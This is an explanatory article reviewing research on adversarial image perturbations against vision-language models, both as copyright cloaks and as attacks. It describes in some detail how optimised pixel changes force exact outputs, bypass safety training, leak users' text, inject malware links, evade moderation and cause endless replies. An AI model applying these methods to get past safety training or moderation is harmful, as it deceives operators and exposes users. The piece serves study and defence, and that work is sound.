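# Adversarial perturbations as protection and as attack: copyright watermarks, denial of service and sponge examples in vision-language models

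## How a faint change to an image can control a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and anyone can download many smaller ones. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and check whether uploaded pictures are allowed. A small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixel values, called an adversarial perturbation, can alter what such a model writes while the picture looks the same to a person.

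Most research treats these perturbations as attacks, but a smaller body of work uses them for protection. A painter, for example, might perturb a picture before putting it online so that models fail to describe it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, claimed both uses for a single method and called it a double-edged sword. Whether the claim holds depends on how a model gets from pixels to words, how large the changes are, and how much the person computing them has to know about the model.

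### From an image to an answer

Haotian Liu and colleagues introduced LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is far weaker than current systems, but it has few parts, all of them public, and many early attack papers used it. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog and types "What animal is this?"

The photograph goes first to an image encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. LLaVA uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. According to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), LLaVA crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches, and the encoder computes one list of numbers, an embedding, for each patch.

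The language model that writes the answer works with word embeddings, so a small trained component, the projector, converts each patch embedding into the same format. The projector in the first LLaVA was a single matrix; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent overview, describes a version that uses a small neural network instead. The projector's outputs are called visual tokens. (In ordinary text, a token is a word or a fragment of one.) The software joins the 576 visual tokens to the tokens of the question and passes them to the language model as one input. Both kinds of token go through the same layers, so the image's pixels can influence the next word just as the words of the question can.

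The language model now computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often the likeliest: "A". It adds that token to the row and runs the model again, which gives "dog". The answer ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry that tells the software to stop. The probability of a whole answer is thus a product:

P(answer) = P(first token | image, question) × P(second token | image, question, first token) × …

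The probability of each word in the answer depends on the image, so a change to the image can affect any word and the point at which the answer stops. The opening matters most because everything later depends on it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that once a chat model had begun its reply with harmful text, it continued in the same way without further interference.

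### Why pixels are easier to change than words

Suppose someone wants the model to answer "A cat" to the dog photograph. With a copy of the model, that person can compute the probability of "A cat" and how it would change if any one color value in the picture went up slightly. The gradient is the list of these changes for every value, and one backward pass through the network computes it. The person moves each value a little in the direction that raises the probability, computes a new gradient for the new picture, and repeats this hundreds of times. Rounding the values to whole numbers then gives an ordinary image file.

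Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because a vocabulary is a list of tens of thousands of separate entries, with nothing a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat". An attacker can compute a gradient for a word's embedding, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no word, so the attacker has to try out substitutions.

Carlini and colleagues tested both text and image attacks. They used brute force to build test problems for GPT-2, a small language model, so that each was certain to have a solution. The better of two existing text attacks solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could alter ten times as many tokens. Their image attack made all four open vision-language models they tried produce a chosen phrase every time. The tasks differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the researchers judged adversarial images "orders of magnitude simpler to create".

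Text attacks improved soon afterwards. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared a newer text attack with perturbed images on LLaVA. The text attack had an 82% success rate at getting the model to comply with harmful requests, compared with 76% for the faintest images that worked well. When the model had to output one exact sentence, the text attack succeeded only 13.5% of the time, while those same images reached 94%. Images therefore have the greatest advantage over text when the attacker, or the protector, needs precise wording.

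Wang and colleagues also found that random noise in the image shifted a model's output probabilities more than swapping words for synonyms did. This is weak evidence that the model is more sensitive to changes in images than in text, because nobody knows how much noise is equivalent to one synonym swap.

Soft prompts offer a better explanation. These are embeddings tuned by gradient to steer a language model. They work well, but an outsider can send a chatbot only text and images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, point out that images get around this restriction because the encoder and projector turn them into embeddings. Their perturbed images made LLaVA answer in French or Spanish, which it did not do when asked in words. But when Bailey and colleagues tried to give an image the same embedding as a written instruction, they could not get close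 enough to affect the model, so they had to optimise for the model's outputs instead.

### The perturbation budget

An image file usually stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one of them may change. At ε = 4/255, a value of 100 may become anything from 96 to 104, a shift of at most 1.6% of the brightness range. Budgets of 8/255 (3.1%) and 16/255 (6.3%) are also common. The budget limits each value separately and does not measure how noticeable the overall change is, so a pattern within 16/255 can still show on a smooth surface such as sky.

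Each of the 150,528 values has nine possible settings, so there are 9^150,528 permitted pictures, a number with more than 143,000 digits. That is too many to search by trial and error, which is why the gradient matters so much.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small shifts to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, then raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative increases the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). No input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n, so for 150,528 values the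 computed change has about 388 times the effect of a random one. Real networks are not linear, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites a series of other attempts to explain the effect.

### What an attack can damage

Security engineers sort damage to a computer system under three headings, and perturbed images can cause each kind.

Adversarial images can break a system's integrity, so that its output is not what it should be. Bailey and colleagues used them to make LLaVA answer every request with an invitation to download a guide from malware.com. Such images can also break confidentiality by exposing private information. In a second test by the same group, they made the model copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker. Finally, adversarial images can break availability, so that the service doesn't work when people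 need it. Wang and colleagues took 161 image and question pairs that models normally answer and perturbed the images by at most 4/255. Each of four open models then refused to answer at least 88% of the pairs.

How much an attacker must change an image depends on the aim. The table gives success rates from Bailey and colleagues for two of the attacks above and for a third, which tried to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

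| Budget | Exact sentence | Leak of the user's text | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |

The jump between 2/255 and 4/255 is steep, and the false fact needed changes too large to call faint. Its percentages come from only 20 questions, so 5% is a single answer. The middle column dips at 8/255, but every picture within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so the search must have missed better pictures. A perturbation may therefore exist even when a search fails to find one.

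### Access to the model, and transfer

All of these experiments were white-box, so the researchers had the model's weights and could compute gradients through it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders have only black-box access and see little beyond the model's answers. The usual workaround is to compute the perturbation on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model.

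Images that force exact wording from one model transfer poorly to others. Bailey and colleagues computed images that made LLaVA output a specific sentence and tried them on BLIP-2, another open model. The success rate was 0% in that direction and in reverse. Training one image against two models at once gave success rates of 99.8% and 80.6% on those two, but 0% on BLIP-2, which had been held out. Two years later, Wang and colleagues listed poor transfer between architectures as a limitation of their own method.

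Attacks that change what a model takes a picture to show have become much stronger. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a source picture until three open CLIP encoders give it embeddings close to those of a different, target picture. Encoders built by different companies represent images in somewhat similar ways, so the attack carries over to other models. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded on average 77.1% of the time against ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On six of those models, the average fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255, the smallest budget in the comparison.

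That test defined success loosely: an attack counted if a language model scored the similarity between the commercial model's captions of the perturbed picture and the target above 0.5. The figures therefore show that an outsider can often make a commercial model describe the wrong scene, but not that the outsider can choose its wording. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives similar examples, in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary browser pages, all describe a panda as a dog. These are selected cases and give no success rate.

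A perturbation can cause harm just by making a model misdescribe an image. When Nie and colleagues perturbed unsafe images and asked GPT-5.5 to moderate them, its detection rate dropped from 76.3% to 9.1%.

### Early history

Research on these changes began with classifiers, networks that only assign a label to a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. They found hardly visible changes that led AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label assorted pictures "ostrich", and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. On images of handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits barely readable, but it was never right after a much fainter computed change. They also discovered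 transfer, in which examples made for one network fool others, at rates that ranged from 2% to 87% among digit classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues later found a much faster way to compute adversarial examples.

For about a decade, adversarial perturbations mainly made models give images the wrong labels. In 2023, once open vision-language models appeared, perturbations could also control the text a model writes. Carlini and colleagues published their image attack in June of that year, and Bailey and colleagues published theirs in September. Also in 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues altered the image descriptions of Google's chatbot Bard with a success rate of 22%, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The models in these papers are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A model that outputs a fixed sentence alerts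 its user, so Zhang and colleagues later made images that LLaVA answers questions about sensibly, but with a slant. For example, LLaVA gives an optimistic or a pessimistic reading of the same share price chart, depending on the perturbation.

Protective uses are older than the attacks on chatbots. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists perturbations against face recognition from as early as 2016. Fawkes, from 2020, lets people alter their portraits before posting them so that a recognition service they have no access to will fail to identify them. Other groups, working mostly without reference to one another, developed perturbations that spoil a picture for training or hinder a generative model from editing it. Perturbations meant to keep multimodal chatbots from extracting private details appear in the survey only from 2025.

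### Dual use

Adversarial perturbations are dual-use in the sense that the same computation can serve both someone protecting an image and someone attacking a system. For example, a perturbation can make a model reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that" when it is given a portrait. A photographer can add such a perturbation to her own work to keep a service from describing her sitter. Someone else can add one to the pictures in a stranger's insurance claim to stop the insurer's software from processing the claim. Both can use the same gradient steps and perturbation budget, but they differ in whose picture is altered and who is harmed when the model fails.

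People studying attacks and people protecting their pictures need different evidence, however. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that full access to a model is the informative case for studying attacks, because it shows the worst that could happen. Protectors can rarely inspect the service that will process their pictures, so they need black-box tests. Wang and colleagues tested their protective use on 874 Van Gogh paintings, against the same four open models as their attacks and mainly with the same full access.

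## The same optimisation with different target outputs

A photographer who wants a model to refuse her portrait and a saboteur who wants it to refuse a stranger's insurance pictures both start by writing the reply they want. Wang and colleagues built a general method on that step, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), which takes any goal expressed as a target text and searches for a faint perturbation that makes the model write it. They tested VMA on eight tasks, only one of which, guarding paintings, is protective.

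VMA contributes a better search and a wider range of target outputs. The VMA paper overstates the method's novelty by calling it the first to control each token of a model's output, since Bailey and colleagues had forced LLaVA to write a fixed sentence two years earlier.

### What the search maximises

The search starts from a picture x, a question, a budget ε and a target text made of tokens t₁ to tₙ. Among the altered pictures x′ that the budget allows, it looks for the one that makes this product as large as possible:

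P(t₁ | x′, question) × P(t₂ | x′, question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x′, question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The probability of the target is a product of token probabilities, calculated as for any other answer. For the dog photograph and the target "A cat", the product has three factors: the probability that the answer opens with "A", that "cat" comes next, and that the end-of-sequence token follows.

At the start of the search the model would still write "A dog", so the program supplies the target's own words as context for the later factors. It gives the model "A" and reads off the probability of "cat", whether or not the model would have written "A" itself. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing a gradient through the model's own word-by-word writing would be slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. Supplying the target's words instead, known as teacher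 forcing, yields all the factors in one pass.

If each target token is the most probable one after the preceding target tokens, greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will produce the whole target. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have a joint probability of only about 0.006, yet greedy decoding produces all ten every time. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would produce them about once in 165 attempts.

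Because such products get very small, programmers usually maximise the sum of the factors' logarithms instead, which is largest for the same picture.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

x′ ← clip(x′ + α × sign(gradient))

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every colour value by the same small step α in whichever direction makes the target more likely. The clip, or projection, then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For example, with a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a value of 100 whose gradient stays positive moves to 101, 102, 103 and 104. The fifth step would take it to 105, so the clip returns it to 104.

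Wang and colleagues first tried PGD on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and images, and report that it failed to give them precise control of the output. They think this is partly because a target text depends on a long chain of sets of probabilities, where an image classifier produces only one, and small errors along the chain add up and make the search more likely to get stuck. They also blame the clip, which cuts off updates abruptly at the edge of the budget.

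Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test the first, and PGD fails less often than the account suggests. In the *Attention Hijacking* experiments, which allowed changes of up to 16/255, PGD produced the exact target in 92.8% of cases on the open model InternVL-2.5, 69.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 26.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. VMA reached 94.4%, 98.8% and 85.6% on the same models, so its advantage ranged from 1.6 to 58.8 percentage points.

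### Two changes to the search

VMA's first change removes the need for the clip. The program no longer adjusts a colour value directly. It adjusts a hidden number z, which can be anything, and converts it into a colour value with the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

x′ = low + s(z) × (high − low), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here low and high are the ends of the permitted range, which are 96 and 104 for the value of 100. The result is 100 when z is 0, about 101.8 when z is 1, and about 103.6 when z is 3. No z takes it beyond 104. A very dark value of 2 has a range of 0 to 6, since brightness cannot be negative. The curve flattens towards its ends, so a value near its limit responds less and less to changes in z but never abruptly stops responding.

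The second change is to replace PGD's fixed steps with Adam, an optimiser that developers commonly use to train neural networks. For each z, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients g and a running average v of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves z by a step proportional to m/√v. The full version also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero and a correction for the first few rounds. If the gradient for one value alternates between +1 and −1 from round to round, PGD moves the value back and forth by a full step, whereas Adam's m stays near zero and the value barely moves. If the gradient is tiny but always points the same way, m and √v are equally tiny, so the value moves a full step.

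Wang and colleagues measured what each change adds by running the search on Phi3, a small Microsoft model, with and without the changes. They call the Adam part momentum.

| Sigmoid | Momentum | Success rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 71% | 104 |
| yes | no | 79% | 71 |
| no | yes | 88% | 45 |
| yes | yes | 96% | 26 |

Momentum adds 17 percentage points by itself and the sigmoid adds 8. Together they add 25, the sum of their separate gains. The fall from 104 rounds to 26 helps anyone who has many pictures to process, and Wang and colleagues say that momentum makes each round only slightly slower.

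This test covers one model, and its precision is limited. In two other tests on Phi3, at what appear to be the same settings, VMA succeeded 90% of the time instead of 96%, so a difference of a few points means little. The four values tested for the momentum coefficient β₁ all gave success rates between 87% and 90%, which give little support to the paper's claim that β₁ has a significant effect. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, clearly matters. Success was 10% at a rate of 0.001, 46% at 0.01 and 90% at 0.1.

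Other groups use similar methods. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, also use Adam with an S-shaped curve to keep the perturbation within its budget. Wang, Liu and colleagues add a shrinking step size, because with a fixed one the image tended to alternate between working and failing in the late rounds. Without this addition, success on the original question fell from 100% to 90% on InternVL-2.5.

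### How reliably VMA produces a chosen text

For the main test, Wang and colleagues randomly combined 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target outputs into 500 cases for each of four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. One target was "Attention! You vision language model could be maliciously manipulated." The prompt in their published examples was a request to describe the image.

VMA succeeded in 94.4% of cases on LLaVA and in 89% to 90% on the other models. The paper gives the overall average as 90.25%, but the 20 figures in its table average 90.75%. The lower figure was probably copied from another experiment in the paper, which tried to make models do a different task from the one the user requested. It is the correct average there for the two larger budgets. Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL also have identical success rates on four of the five prompts (96%, 93%, 78% and 92%). That would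 be a strange coincidence for two different models, so one of those rows may be wrong.

The measure of success is also loose. The paper says comparing the output with the target string would suit this task, but it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the target had manipulated the answer. A reply that contained the target followed by unrelated text could count as a success.

The *Attention Hijacking* experiments are therefore valuable as a check by a different group. The paper counted a success only if the reply matched the target character for character, and it averaged results over five targets of different lengths. Unlike the VMA test, it also checked whether the same perturbed picture still works when the user types another question, using five rewordings of the original question and five unrelated questions for each picture.

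| Model | Method | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| | VMA | 98.8% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| | VMA | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| | VMA | 85.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
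| | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

VMA's central claim holds up when the attacker has full access to the model and knows the question, since the attack can then usually make the model give exactly the chosen answer. When the question changes, it mostly fails, sometimes more often than the simpler PGD. This is probably because the objective includes only one question, so a stronger search fits that question more closely.

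Wang, Liu and colleagues traced the failures to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. When an attack carried over to a new question, the answer's tokens drew mainly on the image in some of the model's layers, a pattern that broke down when the attack failed. Their method adds a penalty to the objective whenever the average attention on image tokens falls below 1.5 times the average on text tokens. In a test with a refusal as the target, removing the penalty cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%, so the penalty seems to cause the improvement there. It matters less for reworded questions, where the method still reached 90.7% without it.

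A model may output the attacker's chosen words and still recognise what is in the picture. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used an attack of the same kind to make Qwen3-VL give a one-word wrong answer, such as "cat", when asked about the main object in a photograph of something else. They then asked three questions in separate conversations: what the main object was, whether the picture showed a cat, and whether it showed the original animal. All three answers were what the attacker wanted in about 24% of cases at 4/255, and the figure was about the same at 16/255. In many of the other cases, the model said that the picture showed both the cat and the original animal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers, and the researchers did not check its scores against human judgement.

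The alternative pushes each visual token of the picture towards the corresponding token of a photograph of the target animal, without using a target text. It succeeded in 38.2% of cases at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. Optimising towards a target text therefore works well for getting exact wording in answer to one question, but poorly for changing what the model recognises in the picture.

Wang and colleagues do give examples in which a model repeated a false answer when the question was reworded. One perturbed image made LLaVA name Vint Cerf instead of Tim Berners-Lee as the inventor of the World Wide Web in reply to two differently phrased questions. But the examples are few, and they use closely related questions and the largest budget. A photographer cannot know what people will ask about her portrait, so the low rates in the table are the relevant ones for her.

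### One picture, four targets

Four people with different purposes could each run the search on that portrait, with a budget of 4/255 and the request "Please describe the image."

The photographer chooses "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that" as the target output. The program raises the probability of "I'm", then of "sorry", and so on up to the end-of-sequence token. Developers train models to write sentences like this, so the program probably doesn't have to raise these probabilities much.

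A second person chooses a string of random tokens as the target, so that the model's description comes out as gibberish. The update rule is the same, but the model's training doesn't help, because random tokens are unlikely to follow one another in ordinary language.

A third person writes a false biography as the target output, saying that the woman in the picture was convicted of fraud in 2019. The program optimises for this text as it would for any other, whether or not it is true or the model has any information about her.

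The fourth person wants the answer never to end. This case fits the objective less neatly because there is no particular text to make more likely. Wang and colleagues describe it as delaying the end-of-sequence token, but give no separate formula for it in their method section. A natural version lowers that token's probability at every position without specifying the rest of the text.

The four searches use the same original portrait, question, budget and update rule, and they produce four pictures that look alike to a person. The table shows what differs, using the criteria that Wang and colleagues applied in their tests.

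| Target output | Person applying it | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | The photographer, to protect her sitter; or a saboteur, to block a service | GPT-4o finds that the reply declines to answer |
| Random tokens | An artist who wants models to fail on a picture | GPT-4o finds the reply irrelevant to the question |
| A false biography | Someone who wants to smear the sitter | GPT-4o finds private or sensitive information in the reply |
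| No end-of-sequence token | Someone who wants to run up the operator's computing costs | The reply reaches 10,000 tokens |

Refusal has two entries in the middle column because both a protector and an attacker can use it as a target. The tests in the last column are less strict than the optimisation objective. The search for random tokens targets one exact string, but its test accepts any reply unrelated to the question, even a coherent one. The biography test accepts any reply that contains sensitive information, whether or not that information is real.

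The other attacks in the paper follow the same pattern. To bypass a model's safety training, for example, the attack targets only the opening of a compliant answer, and the model supplies the rest. Wang and colleagues say they use a judge instead of matching strings because the model can produce this opening and still refuse.

### Are images really more fragile than text?

To explain why the attack works, Wang and colleagues also try to prove that a model's output is more sensitive to changes in the image than in the words.

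The proof uses the certified radius, the size of change within which the output provably stays the same. Calculating it involves adding random noise to the input many times and measuring how often the most common output (pA) and the runner-up (pB) appear. The further pA is above pB, the larger the radius. For simplicity, the proof considers only the first token of the answer. It uses separate formulas for Gaussian noise on images and for word substitutions in text. The conclusion is that the radius is smaller for images.

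The two radii are in different units, since one measures changes to pixel values and the other measures changes to word embeddings. No conversion between them exists. Dividing every word embedding in a model by ten and having the next layer multiply by ten leaves the model's answers unchanged, but makes any radius measured in embeddings ten times smaller. A theorem about which input is more fragile should not depend on that choice of scale.

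Whether the image radius is smaller than the text radius, as the theorem requires, depends on the amount of noise. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the image formula gives a radius of 1.28 times σ, the strength of the noise. The text formula gives 1.61 divided by ω, a parameter that gets smaller as the noise gets stronger. With σ = 1 and ω = 1, the image radius is smaller. With σ = 2 and ω still 1, the image radius is 2.56, which is larger than the text radius. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two perturbations are at "the same level", but that is close to assuming the conclusion. One step of the proof also takes the probabilities to a limit outside the range for which the result is stated.

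Even a valid proof of this kind would be weak evidence of how easily an input can be attacked. A certified radius guarantees that changes within it won't alter the output, but changes beyond it may or may not, so an input with a small certified radius could still be hard to attack in practice.

The supporting experiment, which compares random noise with synonyms, has the same problem with units. It also leaves out the gradient, which the attack depends on.

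*Attention Hijacking* suggests that images may have no special weakness. In one experiment, the researchers left the image unchanged and tuned embeddings appended to the question, as in a soft prompt. Plain PGD then produced the exact target every time on the original question and 91% of the time on unrelated ones, much better than it did with pixels. The comparison is not fair, because tuned embeddings can probably move further than pixels under a budget of 16/255. Still, text no longer looks robust when an attacker can change its embeddings in tiny steps.

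### Transfer and length

According to Wang and colleagues, VMA's two main weaknesses are that its perturbations transfer poorly between model architectures and that the search gets harder as the target output gets longer.

The perturbations transfer poorly because every factor in the objective's product comes from one model's encoder, projector and language model, so the search can exploit quirks that no other model shares. This limitation is acceptable to an attacker who knows that a company runs a particular open model, but usually not to the photographer. She also can't tell from white-box results how large a perturbation she would need. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar note that their budgets include no margin for transfer or for surviving compression and rescaling, and VMA's main results also come from attacks on the model that supplied the gradients.

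Longer target texts are harder to force because the same picture has to produce every token. If each token had a probability of 0.9, random sampling would produce a 5-token target in full 59% of the time, a 20-token target 12% of the time, and a 100-token target about once in 38,000 attempts. To get a long text reliably, the search has to push each probability very close to 1, or at least make every token the model's most likely choice. One wrong token near the start can change everything after it, so a short refusal is much easier to force than a detailed false biography. The endless answer largely avoids this problem, because any text will do as long as it doesn't stop.

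## What counts as a watermark, and whether a perturbation is one

Wang and colleagues call one protective use of VMA watermarking. A painter alters her picture so that a model answers with random characters. This stops the model from describing the picture but, unlike a watermark, gives her no evidence of ownership to show a platform or a court.

### The parts of a watermark

*Watermark-embedded Adversarial Examples for Copyright Protection against Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Takahashi and Kataoka, 2024) describes image watermarking as embedding information in an image to protect it from copyright infringement. The information can be visible, like the logo a picture agency prints across its previews, or hidden.

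A hidden watermark consists of an embedding procedure, which alters the picture according to a secret key, and a detector, which uses the key to decide whether a file carries the mark. The watermark's quality depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unmarked pictures in which the detector reports a mark, and the detection rate, which is the share of marked pictures in which it finds one. The detection rate has to stay high after the compression, resizing and cropping that pictures go through online.

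In a simple watermarking scheme, the owner generates a secret pattern of 150,528 random signs, one for each colour value in a 224 by 224 picture. She raises each value by one level where its sign is plus and lowers it by one where it is minus, a quarter of the change a 4/255 budget allows. To check a file, she subtracts the average brightness from every value, multiplies each result by its sign and averages the products. In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. If the values have a standard deviation of 50 levels, the score is zero, give or take 50/√150,528, or about 0.13. A marked picture scores about 1, with the same spread. Treating any score above 0.5 as a mark gives a false alarm about once in 19,000 unmarked pictures and misses a marked picture equally rarely. She can calculate these error rates in advance, whatever the picture shows, because she chose the signs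 at random.

Editing weakens the mark. If compression removes half the pattern's strength, marked pictures score about 0.5 and the detector misses half of them. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel lines up every sign with the wrong value, so the score drops to about zero unless the detector tries other alignments. Trying 1,000 alignments would raise the false-alarm rate to about 5%, so the owner would need a stricter threshold. She also has to keep the pattern secret, since anyone who has it can subtract it from her picture or add it to someone else's.

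### Cloaks, and marks in training data

In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues distinguish a cloak from a watermark with two conditions. Let x̃ be the protected picture, g the editing it undergoes after release, F the unwanted model and y the output that the model's operator wants. A cloak works if the model fails, that is, if F(g(x̃)) ≠ y. A watermark works if a designated verifier V confirms the mark, that is, if V(g(x̃)) = 1. The second condition also needs a limit on false alarms, because a verifier that output 1 for every picture would satisfy it.

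A training-data mark instead helps an owner find out whether someone used their pictures to train a model. The owner looks for evidence in the model's behaviour, so the check is possible even if the developer has deleted the pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe several approaches. Radioactive Data, from 2020, makes small optimised changes to images, which leave a statistical trace in models trained on them. A later method, DVBW, plants a pattern in a dataset so that a model trained on it reacts to the pattern, and the owner can then query a suspect model. Dataset Inference needs no mark, so it suits pictures that are already online, but its evidence is more probabilistic and more sensitive to later changes to the model.

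A generative model may reproduce a mark from its training images in new pictures. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, suggests that a mark placed uniformly across the training images can become encoded in the parameters of a diffusion model, a common type of image generator.

| | Where the evidence appears | What the owner has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | In the picture or a copy of it | False alarms on unmarked pictures, and detection after editing |
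| Cloak | Nowhere, since the model simply fails | How often the model fails |
| Training-data mark | In the behaviour of a trained model | False alarms on models that never saw the pictures |

A false alarm in the last row means accusing an innocent developer. It is hard to rule out because web-scale training sets contain duplicates and similar pictures from other sources. (Trigger images, which developers use to show that someone has copied a model, are a separate case.)

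A method's name is a poor guide to which of these it provides. InMark, a 2024 method, was introduced as "influence watermarks", but Zhang and colleagues class it with the perturbations that spoil images for training.

### The Van Gogh test

Wang and colleagues tested the protection on 874 Van Gogh paintings. They used random token sequences as target outputs and asked each model to describe the paintings. The table shows how often the protection worked.

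| Model | No perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0% | 86.52% | 95.23% | 99.18% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 90.35% | 96.92% | 98.61% |
| Phi3 | 0% | 78.29% | 87.35% | 93.14% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0% | 84.21% | 97.50% | 98.97% |

Nine of the twelve non-zero percentages don't correspond to a whole number of paintings out of 874, so either the number of paintings varied or the figures average several runs. Even so, it is clear that a perturbation computed for a particular model usually stops that model from describing the painting.

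GPT-4o had the request and the reply, but not the painting, when it judged whether each reply was relevant. A fluent description of the wrong painting would therefore have counted as a failure of protection, which makes this a reasonable and fairly strict test of a cloak.

This test does not evaluate a watermark, because no verifier tried to read a message. The zeros in the table are a useful control showing that GPT-4o did not mistake ordinary descriptions for nonsense, but they don't give the false-alarm rate that a watermark needs. Another person's cloak or a corrupted file could also make a model produce nonsense, and the test would count that as a success.

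Wang and colleagues also call VMA a "robust watermarking technique", but their test varied only the model and the budget, with no compression, resizing or other editing. The only paper they cite for protecting artworks in this way, by Junfeng Guo and colleagues, is about dataset copyright, which calls for training-data marks.

The choice of paintings also shows a limit of cloaks. Van Gogh died in 1890, and his work is all over the internet. In the published example, Qwen2-VL correctly named the painter of the unperturbed picture. It had probably learned about him from other sources, and perturbing a new copy cannot undo that.

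### Could a secret string carry the message?

VMA's defenders have a good counterargument based on the same published example. Wang and colleagues perturbed one painting separately for each of the four models. All four models' replies open with "7~TQ#w9@K" and continue with what looks like the same random string for more than twenty characters. After that the replies differ. LLaVA's, for example, repeats "indini" over and over. A painter could keep such a string secret and use it as her message. VMA would embed the string, and the model would be part of the detector. She would ask the model to describe the picture and check whether the reply opens with her string.

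A coincidental match with the painter's string looks very unlikely. A uniform random guess of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would produce it about once in 32,000⁸, or 1.1 × 10³⁶, attempts.

Models do not choose tokens uniformly at random, however. "A self-portrait by Vincent van Gogh" is also a short sequence of tokens, and models will write it about many pictures. A random string is far less likely, but its probability depends on the model and the picture. If the string appears as visible text in a photograph, a model asked to describe the photograph may copy it out. The owner could calculate the false-alarm rate of the sign pattern without any experiment because the key was random. Here the detector includes a neural network, so she has to measure the rate.

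To do so, she would show the model many unmarked pictures and count the matches. If none of 874 paintings matched, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.34%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million unmarked pictures without a match. If she has the model's weights, she can do better by calculating the probability that the model outputs the string for each unmarked picture, as VMA does for its target output.

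She would also have to guard against forgery, because once the string is public, anyone with the model can use VMA to plant it in another picture. She could deposit the string with a notary before releasing the painting, but after she revealed it in one dispute, it would be much weaker evidence in the next.

The low detection rate is a bigger problem. The string appears only if the service runs a model for which she computed the perturbation, and even then it would rarely appear in the answer to an unrelated question.

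If it works anyway and the string turns up in the captions on a shopping website, the painter has good evidence that the website ran her file through that model, but no evidence that anyone trained a model on it. The perturbation only has an effect while the model processes the file. It changes none of the weights, so the model will describe the next picture normally.

### Making an image generator print a name

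Zhu and colleagues at LY Corporation came closer to a real watermark by attacking diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. These models can also rework an existing picture, so someone might use them to imitate a painter. Many first compress the picture into a smaller set of numbers, called its latent representation, and work on that.

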